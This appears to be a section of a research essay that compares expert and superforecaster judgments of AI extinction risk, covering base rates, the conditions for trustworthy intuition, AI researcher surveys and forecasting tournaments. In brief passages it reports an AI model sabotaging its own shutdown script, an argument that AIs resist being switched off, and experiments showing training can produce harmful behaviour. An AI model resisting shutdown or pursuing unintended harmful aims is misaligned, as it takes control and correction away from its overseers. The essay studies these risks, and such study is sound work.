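The researchers trained a program to detect such comparisons and applied it to about 69,000 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Use of comparison classes correlated with accuracy more strongly than any other feature of the writing they measured. The correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.18 in a separate sample of 485 paid online workers. This supports the argument, but even a correlation of 0.32 corresponds to only about 10% of the variation in accuracy. It also doesn't show that using base rates made the forecasts more accurate. People who used comparison classes also wrote longer explanations, so some of them may have been more accurate because they worked harder.

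The results for superforecasters are less favorable to the argument. Use of comparison classes strongly distinguished people with forecasting training from people without it, and trained teams from trained individuals, but only weakly distinguished superforecasters from other trained teams. When the project judged the other teams on how well they followed their training, it didn't distinguish the two groups at all. Using base rates therefore looks like a skill many people can learn, and superforecasters must owe much of their remaining advantage to something else.

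*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) offers a possible explanation. It divides a forecaster's errors into three parts. Bias is a consistent tendency to go too high or too low. Noise is scatter unrelated to the outcome, as when someone says 30% on Monday and 45% on Thursday although nothing has happened. The third part is a lack of information about the event. The table shows how much each part contributed to superforecasters' advantage 30 days before the outcome, as a share of the other group's error score.

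| Source of the advantage | Over untrained individuals | Over trained teams |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | 23.5% | 16.9% |
| Less bias | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| More information | 8.1% | 6.4% |

Noise reduction accounts for about half of superforecasters' advantage in both comparisons. "Discipline may matter more than creativity here," the researchers write. If so, superforecasters could keep much of their advantage on a subject without precedents, because being consistent doesn't require precedents.

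There are two reasons not to dismiss base rates on this evidence. Satopää and colleagues suggest that base rates may also reduce noise, since people's estimates will vary less if they start from the same count, though they warn that they thought of this explanation only after seeing the results. They also think that reducing bias may require estimating a base rate. Bias matters more than the table suggests when comparing group medians, as the XPT does. In a group of 80 or 90 people, much of the random error cancels out, so reducing each person's noise helps less. A bias that the whole group shares doesn't cancel out, and it's harder to notice without a base rate.

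Good forecasters also have habits that don't depend on precedents. In the Good Judgment data, accuracy had a correlation of 0.28 with dialectical complexity, which means weighing conflicting perspectives against each other. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, Joseph Matveyenko, who had the top accuracy score in a RAND tournament, describes starting from a base rate and then building quantitative models. Without a base rate, the rest of his work would be harder, but he could still do some of it.

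### Can causal understanding replace a base rate?

The XPT groups also agreed on well-documented risks other than natural disasters. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they gave similar answers about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They also largely agreed on three questions about AI's scores on standard tests in 2030. AI was just as new in those questions, but forecasters could extend the trend in past scores. The missing base rate is a much bigger problem for forecasting extinction than for forecasting AI's near-term progress.

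Some skeptics think there is a relevant track record even for extinction. According to a worried participant who summarized their case in the 2023 collaboration, these skeptics see the argument for AI risk as a long chain of reasoning that uses vague concepts such as "intelligence" and lacks direct evidence. Arguments like that have often been wrong. Their record gives a base rate for arguments rather than technologies, and like the record of failed prophecies, it depends on which arguments one counts. It also fits AI risk less well than it did in 2023, because experiments such as those on emergent misalignment now provide direct evidence for one link in the chain, that training can produce harmful behavior nobody intended.

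Causal understanding can support a forecast even without precedents. Before July 1945 nobody had set off a nuclear explosion, so physicists had no past cases to help them estimate the chance that one would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it wouldn't, and they were right. A generalist could not have worked this out from the record of earlier explosives. But in 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

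In both cases the specialists had the best model available, but its accuracy was limited by the measurements behind it. AI researchers have no theory of how models generalize that is comparable to nuclear physics in 1945. Soligo and colleagues take the failed survey as a sign of how poorly the field understands this, and Betley and colleagues call for a "mature science of alignment" that could predict such effects. Causal knowledge therefore matters more when there is no base rate, but it can still be unreliable.

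### Can generalists borrow the knowledge?

Even if specialists know more, forecasters can read their work. For example, they can learn about emergent misalignment from published papers without fine-tuning a model themselves. Karvetski and colleagues found that more accurate forecasters cited more outside sources, so drawing on other people's knowledge seems to be part of the skill. In the XPT, superforecasters could also question the experts on their own teams. If forecasters can absorb the specialists' understanding and weigh it more steadily, specialists keep an advantage only in knowledge that is hard to pass on and in results they learn of months before publication. A delay of months matters little to a forecast for 2100, unless the danger arrives within a few years.

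In practice, this knowledge spread unevenly. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most. He recalled that many of his colleagues suspected recent progress was hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it was a deep mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of cause and effect, and the problem began to look solvable. The knowledge could be passed on, but it took individual attention, and participants had to divide theirs among 59 questions.

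McCluskey also casts doubt on how much the experts could teach others. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any specialist he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he saw only a small part of the tournament. *The Extinction Tournament* raises the possibility that some of the "AI experts" worked on things like robot arms and had hardly encountered arguments about extinction before. The case for specialists depends on their understanding of advanced AI, so it gives little support to the XPT experts' 3% estimate if many of them lacked that understanding, even if it is right about specialists who have it.

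### From mechanism to probability

Knowing how something could happen is different from knowing how likely it is. A locksmith can explain how a burglar would open any door on a street, but an insurer with claims records can better estimate how many break-ins there will be next year. Nobody has comparable records for estimating the risk of human extinction from AI.

The XPT provides some evidence that knowing where AI was going in the next few years didn't determine how dangerous people thought it was. Participants forecast the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024. The experts' median was $65 million and the superforecasters' was $35 million. In his interview for 80,000 Hours, Karger said he expected both to prove too low and the superforecasters' to be further off, which suggests that the experts understood the trend better. But experts who disagreed about that trend didn't differ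 much in their views on risk. The Institute also compared the most worried third of participants with the least worried third and found that their medians were far apart on few short-run questions. The comparison may miss deeper knowledge of how training shapes behavior, which forecasts of spending and test scores barely measure.

Specialists who agree on a mechanism can still disagree about what it implies for extinction. Emergent misalignment could raise a specialist's estimate of the risk, because it shows that a small mistake in training can make a model behave badly in many areas. It could also lower the estimate, because developers can monitor and suppress a single internal pattern behind many kinds of bad behavior. The experiments don't settle how to weigh these considerations. The 20% rate is a share of answers to selected questions, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that such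 tests may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice.

Good technical knowledge can still leave the probability of extinction very uncertain. Suppose extinction requires that developers build a sufficiently powerful AI by 2100, that it turns out hostile to humans, and that it succeeds in killing everyone. Suppose also that a specialist knew the first step had a 90% chance and the second had a 20% chance given the first. If the chance of the last step could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the probability of extinction would be between 0.18% and 9%. That range includes both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, and it's doubtful that expertise in AI covers the last step at all. Specialists would have to rely on judgment to narrow the range, and people normally learn to trust a specialist's judgment by seeing how often it has been right.

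## Does novelty undercut expert intuition as well?

When specialists turn what they know about AI into a probability of extinction, they rely partly on intuition from years in the field. Psychologists who have studied when such intuition deserves trust say it depends less on how much a person knows than on whether the person has had a chance to learn from outcomes.

### When intuition deserves trust

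Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting confident professionals who turned out to be wrong. Gary Klein studied fire commanders and others who make good decisions within seconds. The two psychologists expected to disagree about expertise, but they reached a joint account of it in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

They treat intuition as recognition. A fire commander notices something about the smoke or heat that matches a pattern in memory, and from that gets a sense of what will happen next. This works only if the commander has stored the right patterns. For that, the environment must be regular enough that observable cues reliably go with particular outcomes, and people must be able to learn these regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

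A regular environment can still be uncertain. A poker player can't know the next card, but the odds are stable, so skill shows over many hands. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts and individual stock prices at the other extreme, where the available cues predict so little that practice hardly helps.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. His predictions came true because he felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, which spread the disease.

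People can't tell whether their intuition is sound by how confident they feel. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman rated officer candidates after watching them in a field exercise. He and his colleagues still felt sure of each rating after learning that their ratings barely predicted the candidates' performance. A specialist's confidence in an estimate of extinction risk from AI is therefore poor evidence that the estimate is right.

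James Shanteau, another psychologist, compared professions in *Competence in experts* (1992), a review of studies of how well experienced people did their jobs. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers and intelligence analysts did badly, while physicians, nurses and auditors had mixed results. Shanteau attributed the pattern to differences in the tasks rather than the people. The table lists some of the task features he identified, and its last column applies them to extinction risk from AI.

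| Feature of the task | Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the judgment | Things | Human behavior | AI systems and the people who build and regulate them |
| Stability | Stays the same | Keeps changing | Changes with each generation of models |
| Repetition | Routine | Unique | Unique |
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable | None on the outcome, some on earlier steps |
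| Agreement among experts about what they are looking at | Common | Rare | Rare |
| Division into smaller problems | Possible | Impossible | Possible, but nobody can test some of the parts |

Judgment can sometimes improve in fields where experts have done poorly. Superforecasters did well on the kind of question that intelligence analysts face, perhaps partly because their tournaments scored every forecast, but those questions resolved quickly.

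### AI extinction against both conditions

Chess meets both conditions almost perfectly. The rules never change, a game ends within hours, and the result is clear. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters learn to recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board.

Weather can be irregular, but forecasters get a result every day. Suppose one forecaster gives a rare kind of storm a 3% chance each day and another gives it 0.38%. After 100 days without a storm, someone who initially thought both equally likely to be right should favor the second by about 14 to 1. In the XPT, 3% and 0.38% were the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100, a question that can be tested only once.

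It is harder to say whether AI extinction meets the condition of regularity. A model's behavior in safety tests, the speed at which its abilities grow and companies' responses to warnings may all be reliably related to the eventual outcome. But nobody can learn these relationships by watching outcomes, because there haven't been any, and the relationships could change as the systems change. A forecast may also affect the outcome, unlike a forecast of rain, because a widely believed warning about AI may lead governments and companies to prevent the disaster.

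The feedback that people in AI do get may mislead them in either direction. Developers have released hundreds of models without causing a catastrophe, and each uneventful release makes the next feel safer. But if the danger begins only above some level of ability, harmless releases below that level are weak evidence about models above it. Many safety researchers, by contrast, spend their days provoking models into bad behavior, so they see far more of it than ordinary users do and may come to expect it everywhere.

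Good feedback would also tend to pull experts' estimates together, and that hasn't happened. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, while LeCun has called it less likely than an asteroid doing so. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. According to the essay's headline, the answers will come only when it is too late. That may be a good reason for caution, but it also means that neither he nor LeCun can have learned from experience whose estimate is closer.

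### Past predictions of human-level AI

AI specialists have made enough long-range forecasts of when machines will match human abilities for others to study them. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made from the 1950s onward. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had collected them from the literature. Armstrong and Sotala found that 95 of the predictions implied a date for human-level AI, and they assigned each of these a median year.

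They expected poor results because people who predict AI decades ahead get no timely feedback, and they called the task "simply not suited for good expert performance." Their analysis seemed to confirm this. Expert predictions contradicted one another and looked just like those of non-experts. Both groups most often predicted human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, as had many earlier forecasters whose predicted dates had already passed. They concluded that there was no such thing as an AI expert on this question.

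The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column separating the two groups. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached a prediction. One possible entry was "expert authority," meaning roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgment. There were 62 such entries and 33 others, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and three other well-known figures appeared in both groups because they had sometimes given reasons and sometimes not. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

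Armstrong then grouped the predictions by who made them. AGI researchers here are people trying to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human abilities.

| Who made the prediction | Share expecting human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Share expecting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
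| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, though Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse." The differences could reflect knowledge, but they could equally reflect who enters each field, since someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away is unlikely to spend a career trying to build it. The correction therefore removes the evidence that experts have no special knowledge of the date, but it provides no evidence that they have any.

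The correction didn't fix another problem, the spread of the predictions. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that predictions of human-level AI differ by a century or so, so many of them must be badly wrong, although the group as a whole could still be informative. It also finds that recent predictions have much the same distribution as older ones, a weak sign that new evidence had little effect on them. However, the most common prediction, that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, no longer looks foolish. For someone making it in 2012, it meant human-level AI between 2027 and 2037.

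### What AI researchers say about extinction

AI Impacts later put such questions to researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). In October 2023, 2,778 of them responded, about 15% of those contacted. Most were machine-learning researchers, not safety specialists, so they are closer to the average AI scientist than the XPT's experts were.

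The survey put the question about extinction in four ways, with different respondents seeing different versions.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Median answer |
|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% |
| Advanced AI having an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction | 5% |

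News headlines presented this as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized that message. The first three versions also cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate, so their answers aren't directly comparable with the XPT's 3% for extinction by 2100.

AI Impacts defends the result as robust in its methods *FAQ*. Every respondent who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes of this kind, and the medians were similar across all four versions. This is a fair reply to the objection that a single odd phrase produced the 5%.

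The 10% is still a warning sign. Extinction caused by humans failing to control AI is one form of extinction caused by AI, so the third event in the table can't be more likely than the first. Yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but large random groups with stable beliefs shouldn't differ this way. Kahneman and Amos Tversky found the same pattern at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than another group gave to a break for any reason. Naming a cause makes an event easier to imagine, and people judging by feel may mistake that ease for likelihood.

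Respondents also disagreed widely, despite the similar medians. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean of the 1,321 answers to the first question was 16.2%, more than three times the median. A minority with very high estimates raised the mean. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. About two-thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

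The median probability that researchers gave an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in AI Impacts' first survey in 2016, and again in 2022 and 2023, although over those seven years AI went from winning at Go to writing essays and computer programs. Researchers may have judged that the good and bad news canceled out, or 5% may just be the round number people choose when they think something is unlikely but worth worrying about. Since either could produce a stable answer, agreement between surveys isn't evidence that the estimate is accurate.

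### How wording moved the dates

Researchers' forecasts of when AI will reach human abilities have been much less stable. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years.

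Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for tasks also moved 13 years earlier, and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. Some movement was reasonable, since ChatGPT appeared between the surveys. But respondents with a well-grounded model of AI progress would have given similar answers about tasks and occupations, because the two questions are nearly the same. The published dates also depend on analysts' choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts must decide how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

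AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." At least one forecast was still too late, since the median respondent expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a major open problem in mathematics. The answers also predate nearly two years of rapid progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That result shows concern but not how likely the researchers think extinction is, since someone could want a slowdown at a 1% risk or a 20% risk.

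LEAP's expert panel includes computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, and their forecasts give another measure of consistency. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement among the experts. A reader who relies on one expert's stated uncertainty will therefore miss about half of the uncertainty in the panel.

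Survey results also depend on who agrees to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. In an extreme case, the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a version of the first question in the 2023 survey. Before anyone had spoken, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed. The organizers had changed the wording slightly and asked more than two years after the survey, but much of the difference is probably due to who chose to attend.

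### Is anyone an expert on this question?

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, questioned whether AI researchers are the right experts to ask when AI will transform the world. He argued that no established field covers that question. AI researchers know how to build and test today's systems, which is a different skill from forecasting how later systems will affect society.

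Like AI, climate change calls for long-range forecasts, and climate scientists have a field devoted to them, with shared data, competing models and decades of earlier projections to check against measured temperatures. When Karnofsky wrote, AI forecasting had little of this. He still put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, drawing on several technical reports that approached the question in different ways. He thought people should take the possibility seriously unless a proper field of AI forecasting developed and gave them reason not to.

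Such a field has begun to form since then. LEAP repeatedly collects forecasts from the same people and scores them, and several research groups track AI's abilities month by month. Karnofsky's argument is therefore weaker for the pace of AI progress than it was in 2021. It remains strong for extinction, which also depends on biology, warfare, politics and how well societies recover from disasters. No training covers all of these. A new journal or institute could bring the relevant specialists together, but they would still have no past cases to study.

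Karnofsky's argument removes only the presumption that others should accept the XPT experts' numbers without examining their reasons. If a machine-learning researcher offers a sound reason to expect disaster, that reason is just as good whether or not a field of experts exists to certify it.

### The experts' reply

Defenders of expert judgment can accept Kahneman and Klein's conditions and argue that AI researchers meet them better than critics suggest. Researchers who train models guess whether a change will help, run the experiment and see the result within days or weeks. After doing this hundreds of times, they may develop a good sense of what the next model will be able to do.

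There is some evidence that feedback of this kind improves forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored the predictions he had made as a LEAP panelist (Todd, 2026). He had been too cautious, which he attributed to two mistakes. He had assumed that the faster progress seen since 2024 would partly fade, and he had misjudged how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he found his later forecasts more accurate. One forecaster scoring his own predictions is weak evidence, but this is the kind of learning that Kahneman and Klein describe, and it took less than a year.

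The other part of the reply is that experts don't have to rely on intuition if they can calculate from a theory, as physicists did before the first nuclear test. AI Impacts gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists proposed in 1964 and found in 2012. Kahneman and Klein also accept that simple formulas often outperform professionals when cues are weak, because a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) similarly judged models superior to expert judgment, based on case studies in AI.

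AI has a few models that work this way, including the power law that links computation to error. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from smaller models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much computation.

People have more reason to trust a theory when its earlier predictions have been checked. The theory behind the Higgs boson also predicted the W and Z particles, which physicists found in 1983, so they had good reason to believe the rest of the theory before they found the Higgs in 2012. Predictions used to argue for AI extinction risk have had some success too. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to resist being switched off, since they couldn't pursue the goal afterwards. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut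 it down. This only loosely supports Omohundro's reasoning. He predicted a tendency without giving a rate or date, and a model might interfere with the script for a different reason, such as having been rewarded in training for finishing tasks by any means.

### How far the feedback reaches

Davila Montenegro (2026) points out in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that each step from dangerous abilities to human extinction needs its own argument. Experts also get less feedback on the later steps.

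| Step toward extinction | Feedback available to experts |
|---|---|
| Developers build AI with dangerous abilities | Frequent: new models and test results every few weeks |
| Training gives it harmful aims | Some: laboratory experiments, on systems weaker than the ones that would matter |
| Safeguards fail after deployment | A little: a few years of mostly small incidents |
| AI kills everyone | None |

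Experts' advantage at the first step affects the final answer, but only up to a limit. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 50% chance of arriving this century, and then learned from experts that it was certain, should at most double their extinction estimate if their views on the later steps stay the same. The extinction estimates of the XPT's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight.

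Feedback on progress could matter more if it also changed those later estimates. Davila Montenegro notes that uncertainties about the steps may be linked, so multiplying separate guesses can mislead. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, AI has a 60% chance of acquiring harmful aims and, if it acquires them, a 60% chance of defeating safeguards. If progress is slow, both chances are 10%. The average for each step is 35%, and multiplying the averages gives about 12%. But the chance of both steps happening is 36% if progress is fast and 1% if it is slow, so the correct figure is the average of those, 18.5%. An expert who could tell that progress would be fast would have reason to use 36%.

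This is the strongest argument for extending experts' authority beyond capabilities. Researchers who see early that progress is speeding up may also see that developers will have less time to test their systems. But the 60% and 10% in the example are invented, and an expert estimating the real values has only laboratory results from weaker systems and a few years of small incidents to go on. For the last step, from failed safeguards to human extinction, an AI researcher could ask epidemiologists about pandemics and military planners about nuclear war. They would know more about mass deaths, but none of them has seen an adversary more capable than humans try to kill everyone.

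## Does general forecasting skill carry over to events without precedent?

There are no past cases of extinction from AI for forecasters to learn from. The argument for generalists is that superforecasters have answered hundreds of questions on subjects they had never studied, and found out each time how close they came. If that practice taught them to reason well about unfamiliar subjects in general, they should forecast extinction from AI better than specialists without such practice.

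### The record behind superforecasting

The research began with a discouraging result in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work involved political or economic forecasting and followed their predictions for almost 20 years. According to Jason Collins's notes on the book, a typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and each expert divided ten points among them. Most questions had an answer within five years. Some accounts give a total of about 28,000 predictions and others more than 82,000, probably because the larger figure includes each of the three outcomes as a separate prediction.

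The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule of predicting more of the same. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that qualifications and access to classified information made little difference. Style of thinking mattered more. The people Tetlock called hedgehogs applied one big idea everywhere and often declared outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources and were quicker to say "maybe". The best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%, according to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, and statistical models did better than both groups.

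Tetlock didn't test whether amateurs forecast as well as experts, though readers often take his book as proof that they do. The "dilettantes" who matched his specialists had doctorates and were forecasting outside their own field, according to a comment under Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review of studies on the question. Undergraduates did far worse than either group.

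The stronger evidence for generalists comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in the IARPA tournament from 2011 to 2015. The organizers used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 (0.3²) if the event happens and 0.49 (0.7²) if it doesn't.

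*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years, which included more than 200 questions on subjects from oil prices to the leadership of Zimbabwe. The project's best method of combining forecasts beat the average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%, and 86% of its daily forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Recruiting better forecasters, training them for about an hour, and having them work in teams or markets each contributed roughly 10%, and better statistics for combining the forecasts contributed another 35%. The largest single gain therefore came from statistical methods that an organizer could also apply to AI researchers' forecasts.

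Individual forecasters also showed real skill. AI Impacts reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, and that people who did well on some topics tended to do well on others. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) found that superforecasters stayed accurate for two years running, across hundreds of questions on a wide range of subjects. Someone who forecasts both oil prices and African politics well probably doesn't owe it to special knowledge of either. But oil prices and changes of leader both have long public records. The tournament showed that skill carries over between documented subjects, which is only weak evidence that it carries over to a subject with no record.

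### How far ahead of experts are they?

Beating untrained volunteers is also easier than beating specialists. Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. But they found surprisingly few studies on whether forecasters beat experts, and were unimpressed with the quality of most. They had no obvious reason to play forecasters down, since they run Arb, a research consultancy, and Yagudin co-leads the Samotsvety forecasting team.

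The best-known claim is that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts, who had classified information, by 30%. It appeared in a newspaper column in 2013, and people later supported it with an unpublished study that found a gap of 35%. That study compared the Good Judgment Project's most accurate way of combining forecasts with a prediction market in which analysts traded on outcomes. The winning method used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, and the researchers picked it after seeing the results. When the volunteers traded in a market of their own, their lead fell to about 10%, which is small enough to be due to chance. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, says it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. No one outside the agencies knows how often the analysts were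 forecasting in their own specialty.

A fairer comparison covered 217 questions about infectious diseases. In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin report that experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert. Experts who also had forecasting experience did best. The experts had volunteered for a forecasting project, so they may have been better forecasters than most of their colleagues.

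On these numbers, generalists have a small lead over specialists on questions where both can consult a record of past events. That lead could reasonably break a tie, but it is a weak reason to prefer the generalists' estimate of extinction risk, which is one-eighth of the specialists'. Leech and Yagudin suspected that expertise might help more in forecasting machine learning than in forecasting politics, and gave a 40% chance that it would be better to turn to capable AI specialists who are keen on forecasting.

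### Which parts of the skill need precedents?

Forecasting skill is a bundle of habits, and some of them survive the loss of a record better than others.

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. People learn this from outcomes, and the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project became about as well calibrated as weather forecasters. A general wariness of one's own certainty may carry over to AI, but precision at low probabilities may not, because IARPA picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The XPT's estimates of AI extinction risk, 3% from experts and 0.38% from superforecasters, both fall below that range. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated within the range and still have no idea which of those two estimates is closer to the truth.

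Breaking a question into parts works even when the whole event has no precedent, provided forecasters can estimate each part. Tetlock's example is whether tests on Yasser Arafat's body would find polonium, a radioactive poison. People tend to answer an easier question, such as whether Israel would have been willing to kill him. A careful forecaster asks how long polonium stays detectable and who could have put it there, and both questions have answers in physics and history. The method also reveals disagreements that a single probability doesn't show. Suppose one forecaster in 1997 thought North Korea's government had a 20% chance of surviving ten years, and a 90% chance of building a nuclear weapon if it did. Another put survival at 90% and the weapon, given survival, at 20%. Both would give an 18% chance that the government survives and builds a weapon, but they disagree about each part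 and could learn from each other. For AI extinction, splitting the question makes the early steps easier to estimate, but not the last one.

Good forecasters also revise their estimates often and usually by small amounts. The size of each revision should depend on how much more likely the news would be if the feared event were coming than if it were not. A forecaster who starts at 1% and sees evidence three times as likely if disaster is coming should move to about 2.9%. The forecaster can do this arithmetic without a precedent, but needs some basis for the figure of three. In an election, past campaigns show how well a bad poll usually predicts defeat. With AI, a forecaster has to get the figure from a theory of how the systems work, which is what specialists claim to know more about.

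Of the habits that make up forecasting skill, distrust of long arguments seems to depend least on precedent. If an argument has seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is only 48%, whatever the subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, mostly superforecasters, shared this distrust. But risks that look negligible alone can add up. Five independent routes to disaster with a 2% chance each would together give a chance of almost 10%. Reassuring arguments can be long too. One might assume that developers will notice a fault in time, that governments will make them fix it and that the repair will hold. A forecaster who distrusts both kinds of argument still needs a starting estimate, and superforecasters usually start by assuming that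 things will go on much as before.

### Does "this time is different" have a base rate?

Generalists can defend starting from historical averages by noting how often people have been wrong to abandon them. In Inverse's *The Ability to Predict the Future Is Just Another Skill*, Tetlock objected to giving up on forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro because it was a unique historical event. AI Impacts gives the example of people who thought the Syrian civil war was too unusual for historical averages to be useful, and says such claims have generally turned out wrong. Every event is unique in its details, and if most people who said "this time is different" were mistaken, people who say it about AI probably are too.

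This is a good reason to lower an estimate, but how much to lower it is unclear because nobody has properly counted such claims. Suppose 1 in 20 has proved right, and that AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction if it is different in the relevant way and no chance otherwise. The forecast is then 1%, which lies between the two XPT medians. For the forecast to match the superforecasters' 0.38%, the share of true claims would have to be about 1 in 50. As with failed prophecies, the share depends on which claims one counts. A count limited to claims that a technology would overturn the existing order would include some that were right, about printing and nuclear weapons.

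The Syrian and Greek examples also show why the claim usually fails. There have been many civil wars and debt crises, so the people who called these ones unprecedented had overlooked a usable reference class. That objection doesn't refute someone who has looked for a reference class for AI and found only poor fits.

Critics reply that slow change is also a reference class, and that the skeptics chose it. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the skeptics as somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction look unlikely. The worried participants started from the record of encounters between more and less intelligent species. These starting points affected when each group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the skeptics. The skeptics gave a 90% chance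 that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, so their later date didn't come from doubting the technology.

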